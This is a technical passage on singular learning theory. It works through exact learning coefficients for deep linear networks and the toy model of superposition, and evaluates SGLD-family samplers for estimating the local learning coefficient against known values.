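For two matrices, counting conditions confirms the learning coefficient in the first row. Suppose W₂W₁ = 0 and W₁ has rank k. Restricting a 5-by-5 matrix to rank k takes (5 − k)² conditions. W₂ must also send the k-dimensional image of W₁ to zero, which adds 5k conditions. The total, 25 − 5k + k², is smallest at k = 2 and k = 3, where it is 19. Half of that is the learning coefficient, 9.5.

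The steps in λ are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The two steps of 0.5 are only about 4% of the value of λ where they occur, so an estimator with 10% scatter could miss them even if it were right on average. The last transition does not change λ. At rank 4, one unit is left over in each layer, and the smaller network is the product of two weights, ab. Before the transition ab must be 0, and afterwards it must equal some nonzero number. Each condition removes one dimension, so each contributes 1/2 to λ.

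The low-loss areas around ab = 0 and ab = 1 scale with ε in the same way except for a logarithmic factor. The weights with ab = 0 form two crossing lines, and inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area where a²b² is below ε is 4√ε(1 + ln(1/√ε)). The weights with ab = 1 form smooth curves, and the low-loss band around such a curve has an area proportional to √ε.

In principle, this difference shows up in estimates from a finite data set. The volume law implies that λ̂ should average about λ − (θ − 1)/ln(nβ), with β = 1/log n as before. With a million examples, the correction at rank 4 is 0.09, so the last transition would raise the expected λ̂ from 12.41 to 12.5. A detector would need an error well below 1% to detect that increase.

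Greater depth widens the early steps but leaves the last one at zero. In the three-matrix network that separated the five modes in time, with every layer five units wide, the formula gives 8.5, 10, 11, 12, 12.5 and 12.5 at ranks 0 to 5. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi note that the value at rank 0 stops depending on depth once there are at least as many matrices as units per layer, which for width 5 fixes it at 7.5. The last step is always zero in a network of equal widths, because at rank 4 the excess widths are all 1 at any depth, and setting a product of single numbers to zero takes one condition.

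### From the saddle to a checkpoint

The values in the table are for exact saddles, but a checkpoint is only near one. Its unlearned modes have small but nonzero strengths, so the matrix it computes has rank 5. If we treat that matrix as the truth, the exact coefficient is 12.5 at every training step. λ̂ can detect the plateaus only because it measures the loss at a finite resolution.

The sampling distribution gives a rough estimate of that resolution. If the loss is half the squared error, the sampler can hardly distinguish a mode of strength u from an absent one when nβu² is below 1, or equivalently when u is below √(log n/n). For a million examples this threshold is about 0.0037, and the modes of the five-mode example start below it, at 0.001. For a hundred million examples it is about 0.0004, so λ̂ from an ideal sampler would include all five modes from the start. A larger data set can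 therefore keep λ̂ from showing the stages, even though it brings λ̂ closer to the exact coefficient.

The threshold also affects when λ̂ responds. In the two-matrix case with a million examples, the weakest mode crosses the threshold of 0.0037 at t = 0.66 and reaches its half-rise at t = 3.45. λ̂ should therefore start to respond about 1.3 transition widths before the half-rise. The scoring rule should allow for this lead, as it does for the smaller lead of the loss curve.

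### Wide hidden layers hide every transition

A wide enough hidden layer keeps λ constant throughout training. Take a 5-H-5 network with H above 10. The two outer excess widths add up to 10 − 2r, which is less than the hidden layer's H − r, so the subset contains only the inputs and outputs. Then ℓ = 1, a(ℓ − a) = 0, and the formula becomes

λ = (10r − r²)/2 + (5 − r)²/2 = 12.5

at every rank. The multiplicity is 1 at every rank, so the logarithm gives no signal either.

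Training still has five transitions. From an aligned start, the half-rise times do not depend on H, and the drops in the loss are the same as in the 5-5-5 network. A λ̂ curve that stays flat through such a run is correct, and scoring it as five missed boundaries would count a property of λ as an estimator error.

The signal fades gradually as H grows. At rank 0, λ is 9.5, 10.5, 11.5, 12 and 12.5 for H = 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. At rank 5 it is always 12.5, so the total rise over training falls from 3 to zero. This happens because a hidden layer of at least ten units has room for five directions that W₁ can fill and another five to which W₂ responds, so the product can be zero while both matrices have full rank. At such weights, requiring each of the 25 entries of the product to be zero gives 25 independent conditions, and no other arrangement needs fewer. More generally, λ is H₀H_N/2 at every rank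 if each hidden layer is at least as wide as the input and output layers combined.

Narrow hidden layers have the opposite effect. A 5-2-5 network can learn only two modes, but its coefficients rise from 4.5 to 6.5 to 8, in steps of 44% and 23%. This makes it a better first test of a λ-based detector than the 5-5-5 network, which is suited to testing how small a step the detector can find.

### The coefficient at a given point

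Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient on the set of optimal weights, but other points in the set can have larger ones. Suppose the 5-5-5 network's target is the zero matrix. Any weights whose product is zero then have zero error. If both weight matrices are zero, λ is 9.5. If W₁ is invertible and W₂ is zero, λ is 12.5, because the product stays zero only if all 25 entries of W₂ do.

The difference between the smallest coefficient and the coefficient at a particular point matters when checking an estimator. Furman and Lau compared λ̂ at randomly generated weights with the smallest coefficient, and expected the two to be close without knowing how close. If W₁ is invertible and W₂ has rank 1, the smallest coefficient is 10.5 but the coefficient at that point is 12.5, so a perfect estimate would look 19% too high.

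Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi sort the points by rank pattern, which lists the rank of every weight matrix and of every product of consecutive matrices. Two points have the same rank pattern exactly when a change of basis in each layer, including the inputs and outputs, turns one into the other. Such a change leaves λ the same, so λ only has to be calculated once for each rank pattern, and a network has finitely many of them.

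The set of optimal weights is a union of smooth and singular pieces of different dimensions, and each piece has a largest rank pattern, the one that most of its points share. A point lies on a piece if none of its ranks exceeds the corresponding rank in that largest pattern. The local coefficient is then half the smallest codimension among the pieces that contain the point. For the 5-5-5 network at rank 0 there are six pieces:

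| Largest rank of W₁ | Largest rank of W₂ | Codimension | Half the codimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 21 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 21 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |

When both matrices are zero, the point lies on all six pieces and λ takes the smallest value, 9.5. When W₁ is invertible and W₂ is zero, the point lies only on the last piece. When W₁ has rank 4 and W₂ has rank 1, the point lies only on the fifth piece, and λ is 10.5.

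For deeper networks the codimension comes from a second table, the Kostant partition. It counts, for each pair of layers i and j, how many independent directions first appear at layer i and last survive at layer j. In terms of the rank pattern, with r_ij for the rank of the product that leads from layer i to layer j, and r_ii for the width of layer i, the count is

m_ij = r_ij − r_i,j+1 − r_i−1,j + r_i−1,j+1,

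where any term that refers to a layer outside the network is zero. A sum of products of these counts gives the number of conditions that the rank pattern imposes. Adding r(H₀ + H_N − r) for the requirement that the full product equal B itself, and not just some matrix of rank r, gives the codimension of the piece.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove the link between λ and codimension for the smallest coefficient, and expect it to hold at every optimal point. *From Global to Local* states this pointwise version as a theorem for equal widths, but gives no proof.

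The plateau values do not depend on that step. At a saddle reached from an aligned start, each weight matrix is zero except for the r learned modes, so every entry of the rank pattern (apart from the widths) equals r. This is the smallest possible pattern, because no product of some of the matrices can have a lower rank than the full product. Points of every other pattern come arbitrarily close to points of this one. λ at a limit point cannot exceed its values at the points approaching it, so λ takes its minimum at points with this pattern, and Aoyagi's formula applies.

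### Turning rank patterns into an algorithm

Hitchcock and Hoogland use rank patterns in *From Global to Local* to produce test weights whose local coefficient they know. They first build each weight matrix from zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column, so that the rank pattern is easy to read off. They then find the pieces that contain this point:

1. Set up an integer optimization problem whose unknowns are the entries of a valid rank pattern. The rank of the full product stays fixed, and no other entry may be smaller than in the pattern of the point.
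2. Maximize the sum of the entries. The solution is the largest pattern of one piece.
3. Add the condition that at least one entry must exceed its value in that solution, and solve again.
4. Repeat until no solution remains, then calculate the codimension of each piece and halve the smallest.

Finally, a random change of basis in every layer turns the zeros and ones into ordinary-looking weights without changing the learning coefficient. The change-of-basis matrices have singular values between 0.61 and 1.65, which keeps the weights at a manageable size.

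Each piece requires another optimization, so Hitchcock and Hoogland used the method only for networks of two to five matrices with up to about 10,000 weights. For larger networks they placed the weights at points with the smallest rank pattern, where Aoyagi's formula is enough. Plateaus also correspond to these points, but a run that starts from large weights can end at a point with a higher coefficient. If a detector test includes such a run as a control, finding the correct final value requires the algorithm or a count by hand like the one above.

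### One hidden layer of ReLU units

Aoyagi's 2025 paper extends the exact values to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no ReLU on the output. Each hidden unit is active on part of the input space, where it behaves like a linear unit. The theorem divides the hidden units into groups, treats each group as a small linear network with one extra input for the bias, and adds up the groups' coefficients. It leaves out units that are never active on the data, since their weights do not affect the output.

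The grouping can change the result considerably. Take a network with five inputs, five ReLU units and five outputs. If all five units are active on the same inputs and form one group of rank 5, they act as a single linear map, and the formula with widths 5, 5 and 6 gives λ = 15. If each unit is active on its own region and forms its own group, each contributes 5, and λ = 25. Each unit contributes 5 because it has eleven weights, including its bias, and one rescaling of them leaves the network's output unchanged. The data can therefore determine ten parameters per unit, and the contribution is half that number.

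The result assumes that the network can represent the true function exactly. Treating the network's current function as the true one guarantees this. The result also assumes that the prior, the distribution over weights before any data, has positive density at the optimal weights. Aoyagi also defines the regions for deeper ReLU networks, but states the theorem only for one hidden layer. The theorem does not cover the toy model of superposition, because that model applies its ReLU to the output and its two matrices are transposes of each other.

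## Calculating the plateaus of the toy model of superposition

The toy model of superposition has 18 families of critical points whose losses are known exactly. Exact learning coefficients have been published for the three families with the lowest losses.

### Where the closed-form loss comes from

The model in the main experiments of Chen and colleagues has six arrows in the plane, W₁ to W₆, and six biases, for a total of 18 parameters. Each training example has one active feature, chosen uniformly from the six, with a size μ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

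When feature i is active, output j is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). Ideally, output i equals μ and the other five equal zero. Each output is a straight line in μ, cut off at zero, so its squared error is a simple polynomial on either side of the cut. Integrating over μ gives the average error of each output:

- A wrong output with a negative bias b contributes (p + b)³/(3p) if p = Wᵢ·Wⱼ is greater than −b. Otherwise it stays silent and contributes nothing.
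- The right output contributes [(1 − a)² − 3(1 − a)b + 3b² + b³/a² + b³/a]/3, where a is the squared length of Wᵢ, if b is negative and a is greater than −b. With a positive bias, the last two terms drop out.
- A right output that never switches on contributes 1/3, the average of μ².

The loss L is the sum of these contributions over all 36 pairs of features and outputs, divided by six. We work with H = 18L, because a feature that the network does not represent then adds exactly 1 to H.

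This formula holds only when one feature is active at a time. If two features are active at once, each output depends on the sizes of both, and the integrals above do not apply. Elhage and colleagues' original data allow several active features at once, and the single-feature case is the limit in which features become very rare. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) maps phases of the toy model numerically, using the losses and weights of trained models, and does not locate the critical point between phases precisely. A detector test that needs exact plateau losses should therefore use models trained on single-feature data.

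### Squares, pentagons and hexagons

In a regular k-gon, k arrows have the same length l and the same bias b, with equal angles between them. Any remaining arrows have length zero and a negative bias, so the network ignores their features. With five to eight arrows, only neighbouring arrows are less than 90° apart, so each output picks up interference from just two other features. One represented feature then adds

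h = (1 − a)² − 3(1 − a)b + 3b² + b³/a² + b³/a + 2(q + b)³/q

to H, where a = l² and q = a·cos(360°/k). Setting the derivatives of h with respect to a and b to zero gives the length and the bias. The square is simpler, because its four arrows are at right angles or opposite each other and do not interfere.

| Polygon | Arrow length l | Bias b | Cost h per represented feature | Loss L with six features |
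|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (4-gon) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11111 |
| Pentagon (5-gon) | 1.17046 | −0.28230 | 0.0475 | 0.06874 |
| Hexagon (6-gon) | 1.32053 | −0.61814 | 0.1446 | 0.04819 |

The pentagon's loss, for example, is (5 × 0.0475 + 1)/18, where the 1 comes from the sixth feature, which the pentagon doesn't represent. The hexagon represents all six features, but its error on each is about three times the pentagon's error on each of its five.

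The negative biases work as thresholds. When a feature of size μ is active in the hexagon, the right output is 1.744μ − 0.618 and each neighbouring output is 0.872μ − 0.618. The neighbouring outputs stay at zero until μ reaches 0.71, which removes most of the interference, but the right output also stays at zero until μ reaches 0.35. In the pentagon, where the arrows are further apart, a weaker bias is enough, and the right output switches on at 0.21.

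*Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers a more general explanation for such shapes. Its theory predicts that if the features use all the capacity of the hidden layer, gradient flow has stable fixed points at tight frames. A tight frame is a set of arrows that covers every direction of its space equally, such as the arrows from the center of a regular polygon to its corners.

### Variants with positive or strongly negative biases

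A feature without an arrow can have a positive bias instead of a negative one. Its output is then the same for every input, and the best constant is the feature's average value. Each feature is active a sixth of the time and averages 1/2 when active, so this value is 1/12. Using it reduces the feature's loss from 1 to 0.875. Chen and colleagues mark each such bias with a plus sign, so a 5⁺-gon is a pentagon whose sixth bias is 1/12.

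A corner of the square can also have a bias so negative that its output never switches on, which Chen and colleagues mark with a minus sign. Each of these dead corners adds one ignored feature. They have observed such variants only for squares. With σ positive biases and φ dead corners, the loss is

L = (2 + φ − σ/8)/18.

The loss ranges from 0.0972 for a square with two positive biases to 1/3 for a network whose outputs are all zero. With σ between 0 and 2 and φ between 0 and 4, there are 15 kinds of square. Two kinds of pentagon and the hexagon bring the total to 18.

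All 18 losses are different, so the exact loss of a plateau identifies its polygon. But the closest two are only 0.0069 apart, and the loss on a finite data set is not accurate enough to separate them. For a perfect square, the average loss over 1,000 random examples has a standard deviation of 0.0074, because the number and size of the ignored features vary between data sets. Inserting the checkpoint's weights into the closed-form loss is therefore a better way to label a plateau than reading the training loss.

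### Counting the free parameters

For the three lowest losses, Chen and colleagues derive exact learning coefficients.

| Critical point | λ | Loss L |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Near each of these points, suitable coordinates turn the loss into a constant plus a sum of squares. Each square adds 1/2 to λ, as in the earlier example of w₁² + w₂², where λ = 1. We therefore only have to count the directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss, subtract them from 18, and halve the result:

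- The hexagon has one free direction. Turning all six arrows together leaves every angle and length the same, and any other small change raises the loss. So λ = 17/2 = 8.5.
- The pentagon has four. Besides the rotation, the sixth arrow can move slightly in both dimensions and the sixth bias can take any sufficiently negative value, because the sixth output stays silent and the sixth feature is too weak to switch on the others. So λ = 14/2 = 7.
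- The 5⁺-gon has only the rotation. A positive sixth bias has to equal 1/12, and because that output is now always on, any change to the sixth arrow affects the loss. So λ is again 8.5.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives half the number of parameters as the upper limit for λ in singular models. Here the limit is 9, and rotational symmetry alone makes the hexagon's λ smaller than that.

In test weights for the pentagon, the sixth arrow can point in any direction if its bias is below −0.2823 and its length is less than 0.24. An informal guide by Chen and colleagues allows a length of up to √0.2823, or 0.53. That limit is too high, because at that length the sixth feature would switch on at least one of the pentagon's outputs and raise the loss.

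All the squares in these sums have positive coefficients, so the three points are local minima, not saddles. The definition of λ therefore applies to them without relabelling the data, and a run under pure gradient flow stays at such a minimum once it has settled there. The pentagon's flat region, however, has an edge where the sixth bias reaches zero, and beyond it the loss falls towards the 5⁺-gon.

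A move from the 5⁺-gon to the hexagon would lower the loss by 22% but leave λ at 8.5, so λ̂ should not change. At all three points in the table, λ equals its upper bound of half the codimension, as in deep linear networks, so these values do not test whether an estimator works where λ is below that bound.

### What is proved, and why squares are harder

Chen and colleagues establish that regular polygons with five to eight arrows are critical points by solving the two equations for length and bias numerically and checking the second derivatives. They prove that these polygons remain critical points when the model has additional features that it ignores, whose biases are either negative or the special positive value. They found no regular polygon that uses every feature for any number of features from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four, and they conjecture that none exists for larger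 such numbers. They conjecture that one always exists for multiples of four above eight. They do not claim to have found every critical point of the six-feature model, so a plateau at an unlisted loss is not necessarily a detector error.

The square is also a critical point, but the loss is not analytic there, so no single power series describes it on all sides. Neighbouring arrows are exactly 90° apart and the biases are zero, so each output is at the point where ReLU switches on. If the angle between two neighbours shrinks slightly, they interfere and the loss rises with the square of the change, but if it grows, they do not interfere. The second derivative therefore depends on the direction of the change, and counting squared terms gives different answers on different sides. For four features, Chen and colleagues obtain 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, and for more than four they regard the theoretical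 value as unknown.

The volume law does not need second derivatives, so the conditions on the parameters can be counted directly. Every error term is non-negative, so each can rise by only about ε if the loss is to stay within ε of its value at the square. This keeps the four lengths and four biases within about √ε of their exact values, and keeps the angle between any two neighbours from falling more than about √ε below 90°. Since the four angles sum to 360°, none of them can grow by much more than that either. The four lengths, four biases and three independent angles give 11 conditions, so λ = 5.5 for the four-feature model, the highest of the four values.

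In the six-feature model, the two leftover arrows also have to stay within about √ε of zero, because the square has no negative biases to offset interference and an arrow in any direction is less than 90° from at least one corner. This adds four conditions, so λ = 15/2 = 7.5. By sampling, Chen and colleagues estimated λ at 5.3 for this square and 7.7 for the pentagon. The square's λ is therefore slightly above the pentagon's exact value of 7 by our count, but well below the pentagon's by their estimates. Until someone resolves this difference, the squares are reliable references for the loss of a plateau but not for λ̂.

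### A transition in the number of examples

In the predicted transition, most of the posterior probability moves from around the pentagon to around the hexagon as the number of examples n increases. The posterior gives each weight setting w a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss over the n examples.

The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total probability weight, before normalization, so the region with the lowest F dominates. Near a polygon with loss L,

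F ≈ nL + λ log n + C.

The first term measures how badly the polygon fits the data. The second follows from the volume law, because only weights with an excess loss of about 1/n or less keep much probability, and their volume shrinks as n^(−λ). The full expansion also contains a log log n term, but it vanishes at these points because their multiplicity is 1. When n is small, a polygon with a low λ can be more probable than one with a lower loss, but the loss term dominates as n grows.

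To find the crossing, Chen and colleagues set the two free energies equal. From pentagon to hexagon, the loss changes by −0.02055 and λ by 1.5. For the constant C, they use the prior, a standard normal distribution on every parameter, which penalizes a point by half its squared distance from zero. This penalty is 3.624 for the pentagon and 6.378 for the hexagon, which has longer arrows and larger biases. The equation is therefore

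−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.754 = 0,

and its solution is n = 601.

Without the constant, the crossing would be at about 445 examples. Near 600, each additional unit of difference between the constants moves it by about 55 examples. The prior penalty is also approximate, because the pentagon's value assumes a sixth bias close to zero. If that bias is −1, the penalty rises by 0.5 and the crossing moves to about 573. The constant also leaves out how steeply the loss rises around each polygon and how large the pentagon's flat region is. According to *Math for AI safety*, the remainder in the expansion converges to a random quantity, so more data does not remove it. The prediction is best read as several hundred examples, with an uncertainty of perhaps a hundred or more.

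A factor of 2 in the definition of the loss matters even more. Chen and colleagues use half the squared error to define the probability of an example, but L in their calculation is the full squared error. If L includes the half, the same equation gives a crossing at about 1,317.

### Checking the prediction by sampling

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew weights from the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which uses gradients to make long moves through parameter space. They generated ten data sets for each n and ran six chains on each data set from random starting points. They discarded the first 500 steps of each chain and kept every tenth sample from the next 5,000. They classified the samples by the number of corners of the smallest convex shape around the six arrows and by the number of positive biases.

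The hexagon overtook the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700. This fits the calculation without the factor of one half, so the sampler probably used the full squared error too, but anyone repeating the experiment should check. The 5⁺-gon rarely appeared, which also agrees with the theory. By the free energy formula, it would overtake the pentagon only at about n = 1,600, when the hexagon already dominates.

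The close match with 601 is partly luck. Even in the formula, the hexagon's share of the probability (relative to the pentagon) rises gradually, from 10% at about 480 examples to 90% at about 720. The choice of data adds more scatter. On 600 random examples, the difference in total loss between a given hexagon and a given pentagon has a standard deviation of about 4, enough to move the crossing by more than 200 examples. Averaging over ten data sets reduces this shift to about 70 examples. The posterior can also concentrate on pentagons that leave out whichever feature happens to matter least in the data, which favours the pentagon and delays the crossing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the transition exists and that the formula gives its approximate position, but it cannot confirm the constant.

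Only intermediate sample sizes are usable. Below about 400 examples, the posterior is so spread out that many samples are not close to any known polygon, which makes the classification unreliable. At 4,000 examples, most chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, although the hexagon has a lower loss and the same λ. Chen and colleagues inspected clusters by eye at 500, 700 and 1,000 examples and confirmed the change in dominant polygon.

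The proposed Bayesian antecedent hypothesis links these transitions to ordinary training. Under this hypothesis, whenever gradient descent moves from one critical point to another, the posterior makes the same move as the number of examples increases. The reverse need not hold, because a high barrier between two polygons can stop gradient descent without affecting which of them has more posterior probability. If the constants are similar, the hypothesis requires λ to rise whenever the loss falls. The exact values confirm this for the move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, but for moves that start at a square, the evidence comes from estimated coefficients. If the count of 7.5 for the plain square is right, a move from there to the pentagon would lower λ.

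## Testing an estimator where the learning coefficient is known

A detector that relies on λ̂ needs accurate estimates, or at least estimates that rise when λ rises. We can check this without training anything, by running the sampler around weights whose exact λ is known from theory and comparing λ̂ with it.

### The procedure

1. Choose the depth, the layer widths and the rank of a deep linear network, and build weights w* with a known λ, for example from matrices of zeros and ones followed by a random change of basis.
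2. Draw n random inputs and label them with the network's own outputs, so that the loss at w* is exactly zero.
3. Set β = 1/log n, and choose the batch size, the step size ε, the number of steps and the confinement strength γ, which controls how firmly the sampler stays near w*.
4. Start at w* and repeat the SGLD update w ← w − (ε/2)[nβg + γ(w − w*)] + √ε·η, where g is the gradient of the average loss on a random batch and η is a vector of standard normal noise.
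5. Discard the first part of the chain, called the burn-in, during which the sampler is still spreading out from w*.
6. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ to get λ̂. The relative error is (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low.
7. Repeat with many networks, and record the average error, the scatter and the number of failed runs.

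Noise-free labels remove a large source of error from step 6. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.001 in the loss at w* shifts λ̂ by about 72. The benchmark in *From Global to Local* adds noise to the labels and uses the loss on the first batch as its baseline, so some of the scatter in its results may come from the baseline rather than the samplers.

A single curved direction shows what the settings do. Suppose the loss rises as hu²/2 along one coordinate u, which contributes exactly 1/2 to λ. If the sampler uses the gradient over all the data, its estimate after t small steps is about

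λ̂ ≈ ½ · (nβh/A) · (1 − e^(−εAt)) / (1 − εA/4), with A = nβh + γ.

The first fraction accounts for confinement, which lowers the estimate only if γ is comparable to nβh. At γ = 1 and a million examples, this requires a curvature h of around 0.00001 or less. The exponential accounts for stopping too early, so a short chain or a tiny step also lowers the estimate. The denominator accounts for large steps, which raise the estimate and make the chain diverge at εA = 4.

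A real network's loss has many directions with different curvatures, and the chain uses the same step size ε in all of them. The steepest direction limits how large ε can be, and the flattest determines how long the chain must run.

### 545 random networks

Furman and Lau ran the first large test of this kind, on 545 random deep linear networks with about a thousand to a hundred million weights. They tuned the sampler once for each size class:

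| Weights | Layers | Widths | Step size ε | Steps | Examples n | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
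| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

All runs used batches of 500 examples and γ = 1, and kept only the last 10% of each chain. The inputs were uniform between −10 and 10. Each weight matrix had a 50% chance of being reduced to a random lower rank, so the tests included low-rank maps.

Furman and Lau found that λ̂ followed the theoretical value across the whole range of sizes. It also did so when they first trained the networks for 50,000 steps and sampled around the resulting weights. They show the agreement in plots but give no single error figure. Some chains diverged and are missing from the results, so the agreement describes only the chains that did not diverge.

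Anyone repeating the test should check the scale of the weights. Furman and Lau write that they drew every entry from a standard normal distribution. Ten such matrices of width 1,000 would stretch a typical input by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and the sampler would be unstable at every step size in the table, so they presumably used smaller weights. Dividing each entry by the square root of the layer width avoids the problem.

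In another experiment, Furman and Lau checked whether small batches distort the estimate. They compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older sampler that uses the full data set at every step and rejects some proposed steps to correct numerical errors. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two samplers gave nearly the same λ̂ for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD's computational advantage grew with the amount of data. This agreement supports using small batches on a nonlinear network, but it does not show that either sampler found the true λ, which is unknown for that network.

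Lau, Furman and colleagues later published the linear-network tests with the same settings in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), alongside estimates for image and language models.

### Two diagnostics for the sampler

Furman and Lau call the step size the most important setting, and they recommend choosing it with the acceptance probability that MALA would assign to each SGLD step. Let U(w) = nβL(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖². For a step from w to w′, the acceptance probability is

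min( 1, e^(U(w) − U(w′)) · q(w|w′) / q(w′|w) ),

where q(w′|w) is proportional to exp(−‖w′ − w + (ε/2)∇U(w)‖² / (2ε)). (Furman and Lau print q for noise of variance 2ε, so their formula needs half the step size that the SGLD update uses.) SGLD never rejects a step, so the number serves only as a warning. Calculating it on one step in twenty is enough.

The recommended range for the average acceptance is 0.9 to 0.95. Lower values indicate numerical error, so the step size should be reduced. Higher values mean the sampler could take larger steps and finish sooner. Furman and Lau reverse this advice, contradicting their own explanation, and Lau and colleagues repeat the mistake. For an idealized network with 10,000 equally curved directions, an acceptance of 0.9 corresponds to εA of about 0.05, and the step size then inflates λ̂ by only about 1%.

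The other diagnostic is the loss trace, which records the loss at each step of the chain. The loss should rise from its value at w* and then level off, and the average should include only the level part. If the trace is still rising, even slowly, the estimate can be far too low. Furman and Lau advise tuning each model size separately, because larger networks tend to need smaller steps and therefore longer chains. Even within a size class, their acceptance rates varied widely, and a tail of low values suggested that some runs were unstable.

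If the labels do not come from the network itself, λ̂ can turn negative. A larger γ helps prevent this, but if γ is too large, the samples reflect the confinement instead of the loss. Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10, and using smaller steps and a longer chain.

### The reference value was only a lower bound

The agreement in these tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because Furman and Lau compared estimates at random optimal weights with the smallest λ on the whole optimal set. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that this value is only a lower bound on λ at the point being tested.

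The gap can be substantial in large networks too. In a network of ten matrices with equal, large widths, λ is half the square of the width at a point where one matrix has half of full rank and the others are invertible. This is about 13% above the smallest value, so an estimator that was 11% too low would have appeared exact in the comparison. An error of this size is also hard to see on the logarithmic axes of Furman and Lau's main plot. The tests still show that λ̂ is roughly the right size over five orders of magnitude in the number of weights, but they cannot establish its accuracy to within a few percent.

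Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark compares each estimate with the exact λ at the tested point. It uses two kinds of points:

- Special points have the smallest possible rank pattern and are the most degenerate optimal weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested them in four size classes, from 100,000 to 100 million weights.
- Generic points come from matrices with independently chosen ranks and are usually less degenerate. These networks had at most about 10,000 weights.

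### Five samplers compared

The benchmark compares plain SGLD with four variants. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD divides each weight's step size by a running average of the size of that weight's gradient. AdamSGLD does the same, and also replaces the gradient with its running average. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) adds momentum and constant friction. The stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) also adds momentum, but adjusts the friction as it runs.

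Every chain had 50,000 steps, of which the first 45,000 were burn-in. The data sets had a million examples, the batches had 500, and γ was 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested 100 networks with one chain each and tried a range of step sizes for every sampler. They recorded the relative error, the share of runs that ended in numerical failure, and the share of network pairs that the estimates ranked correctly.

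On large networks at special points, the two adaptive samplers (RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD) did best. Every sampler had a near-zero average error at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, with both a small average error and less scatter. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, narrower at 100 million, and uncertain at 100,000.

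The tests on small networks gave a different ranking:

| Sampler | Special points, small networks | Generic points, small networks |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, with large scatter | Accurate |
| RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD | Slightly too high | Consistently too high, with little scatter |
| AdamSGLD | Slightly too high | Consistently too high, with little scatter |
| SGHMC | Accurate on average | Accurate, with less scatter |
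| SGNHT | Accurate on average | Accurate, with less scatter |

Here the two momentum samplers were the best overall. No one yet knows whether they are also the best at generic points in large networks, because calculating the exact λ there takes too long. The sampler should therefore be chosen by testing at the size of the network the detector will run on.

Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD to AdamSGLD partly because its failures are easier to notice. When its step size is too large, the loss trace shows large spikes and λ̂ jumps to values orders of magnitude above half the number of weights, the theoretical maximum. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces show no obvious sign of the problem. Visible failures are much safer in a network without a known λ, where a plausible but wrong estimate could go unnoticed.

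### Why plain SGLD comes out low at degenerate points

This is probably because the sampler does not have time to explore the flattest directions. One example is a network of five 5-by-5 matrices that has learned one mode of strength 1, at a special point, with a million examples and whitened inputs. Its exact λ is 9.5. Nine curved directions contribute 4.5 of this, and the other 5 comes from a block of four leftover units per layer, in which every weight is zero.

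The output of that block is a product of five small matrices, so its squared error grows with the tenth power of the size of the weights. Near zero the gradient is negligible, so the sampler moves by random noise alone. After t steps, each weight in the block has variance εt, and the expected excess loss is 4⁶(εt)⁵. The block contributes its full 5 to λ̂ only once εt reaches about 0.028.

The curved directions require a small step size ε. In the steepest one, A is about 720,000, so keeping εA at 0.05 requires ε to be about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The sampler then needs at least 400,000 steps. After 50,000 steps, the leftover block has contributed only about 0.0001, and λ̂ is close to 4.5, less than half the true value. With two matrices instead of five, the same calculation gives only about 6,600 steps, so the number of steps needed grows quickly with depth.

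This estimate would pass both diagnostics. The acceptance probability depends mainly on the curved directions, where the step size is suitable. The loss trace levels off once those directions have settled, and because the block's contribution grows as t⁵, the trace stays flat for a long time before it rises again. Only a comparison with the known λ shows that the estimate is half the true value.

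Larger steps help less than the calculation suggests. An eightfold increase would let the block spread out within 50,000 steps, but it would inflate the contribution of the steepest direction by about 11%. In the benchmark, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that raising the step size of plain SGLD at special points improved accuracy only slightly and caused more numerical failures.

This explanation also fits SGLD's good results at generic points. Where only one matrix has reduced rank and the others are invertible, the optimal weights form a smooth surface. The loss curves in every direction off that surface, so the sampler settles quickly in all of them. Many of Furman and Lau's random networks were probably close to this case, since about half of their matrices kept full rank.

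### What preconditioning changes

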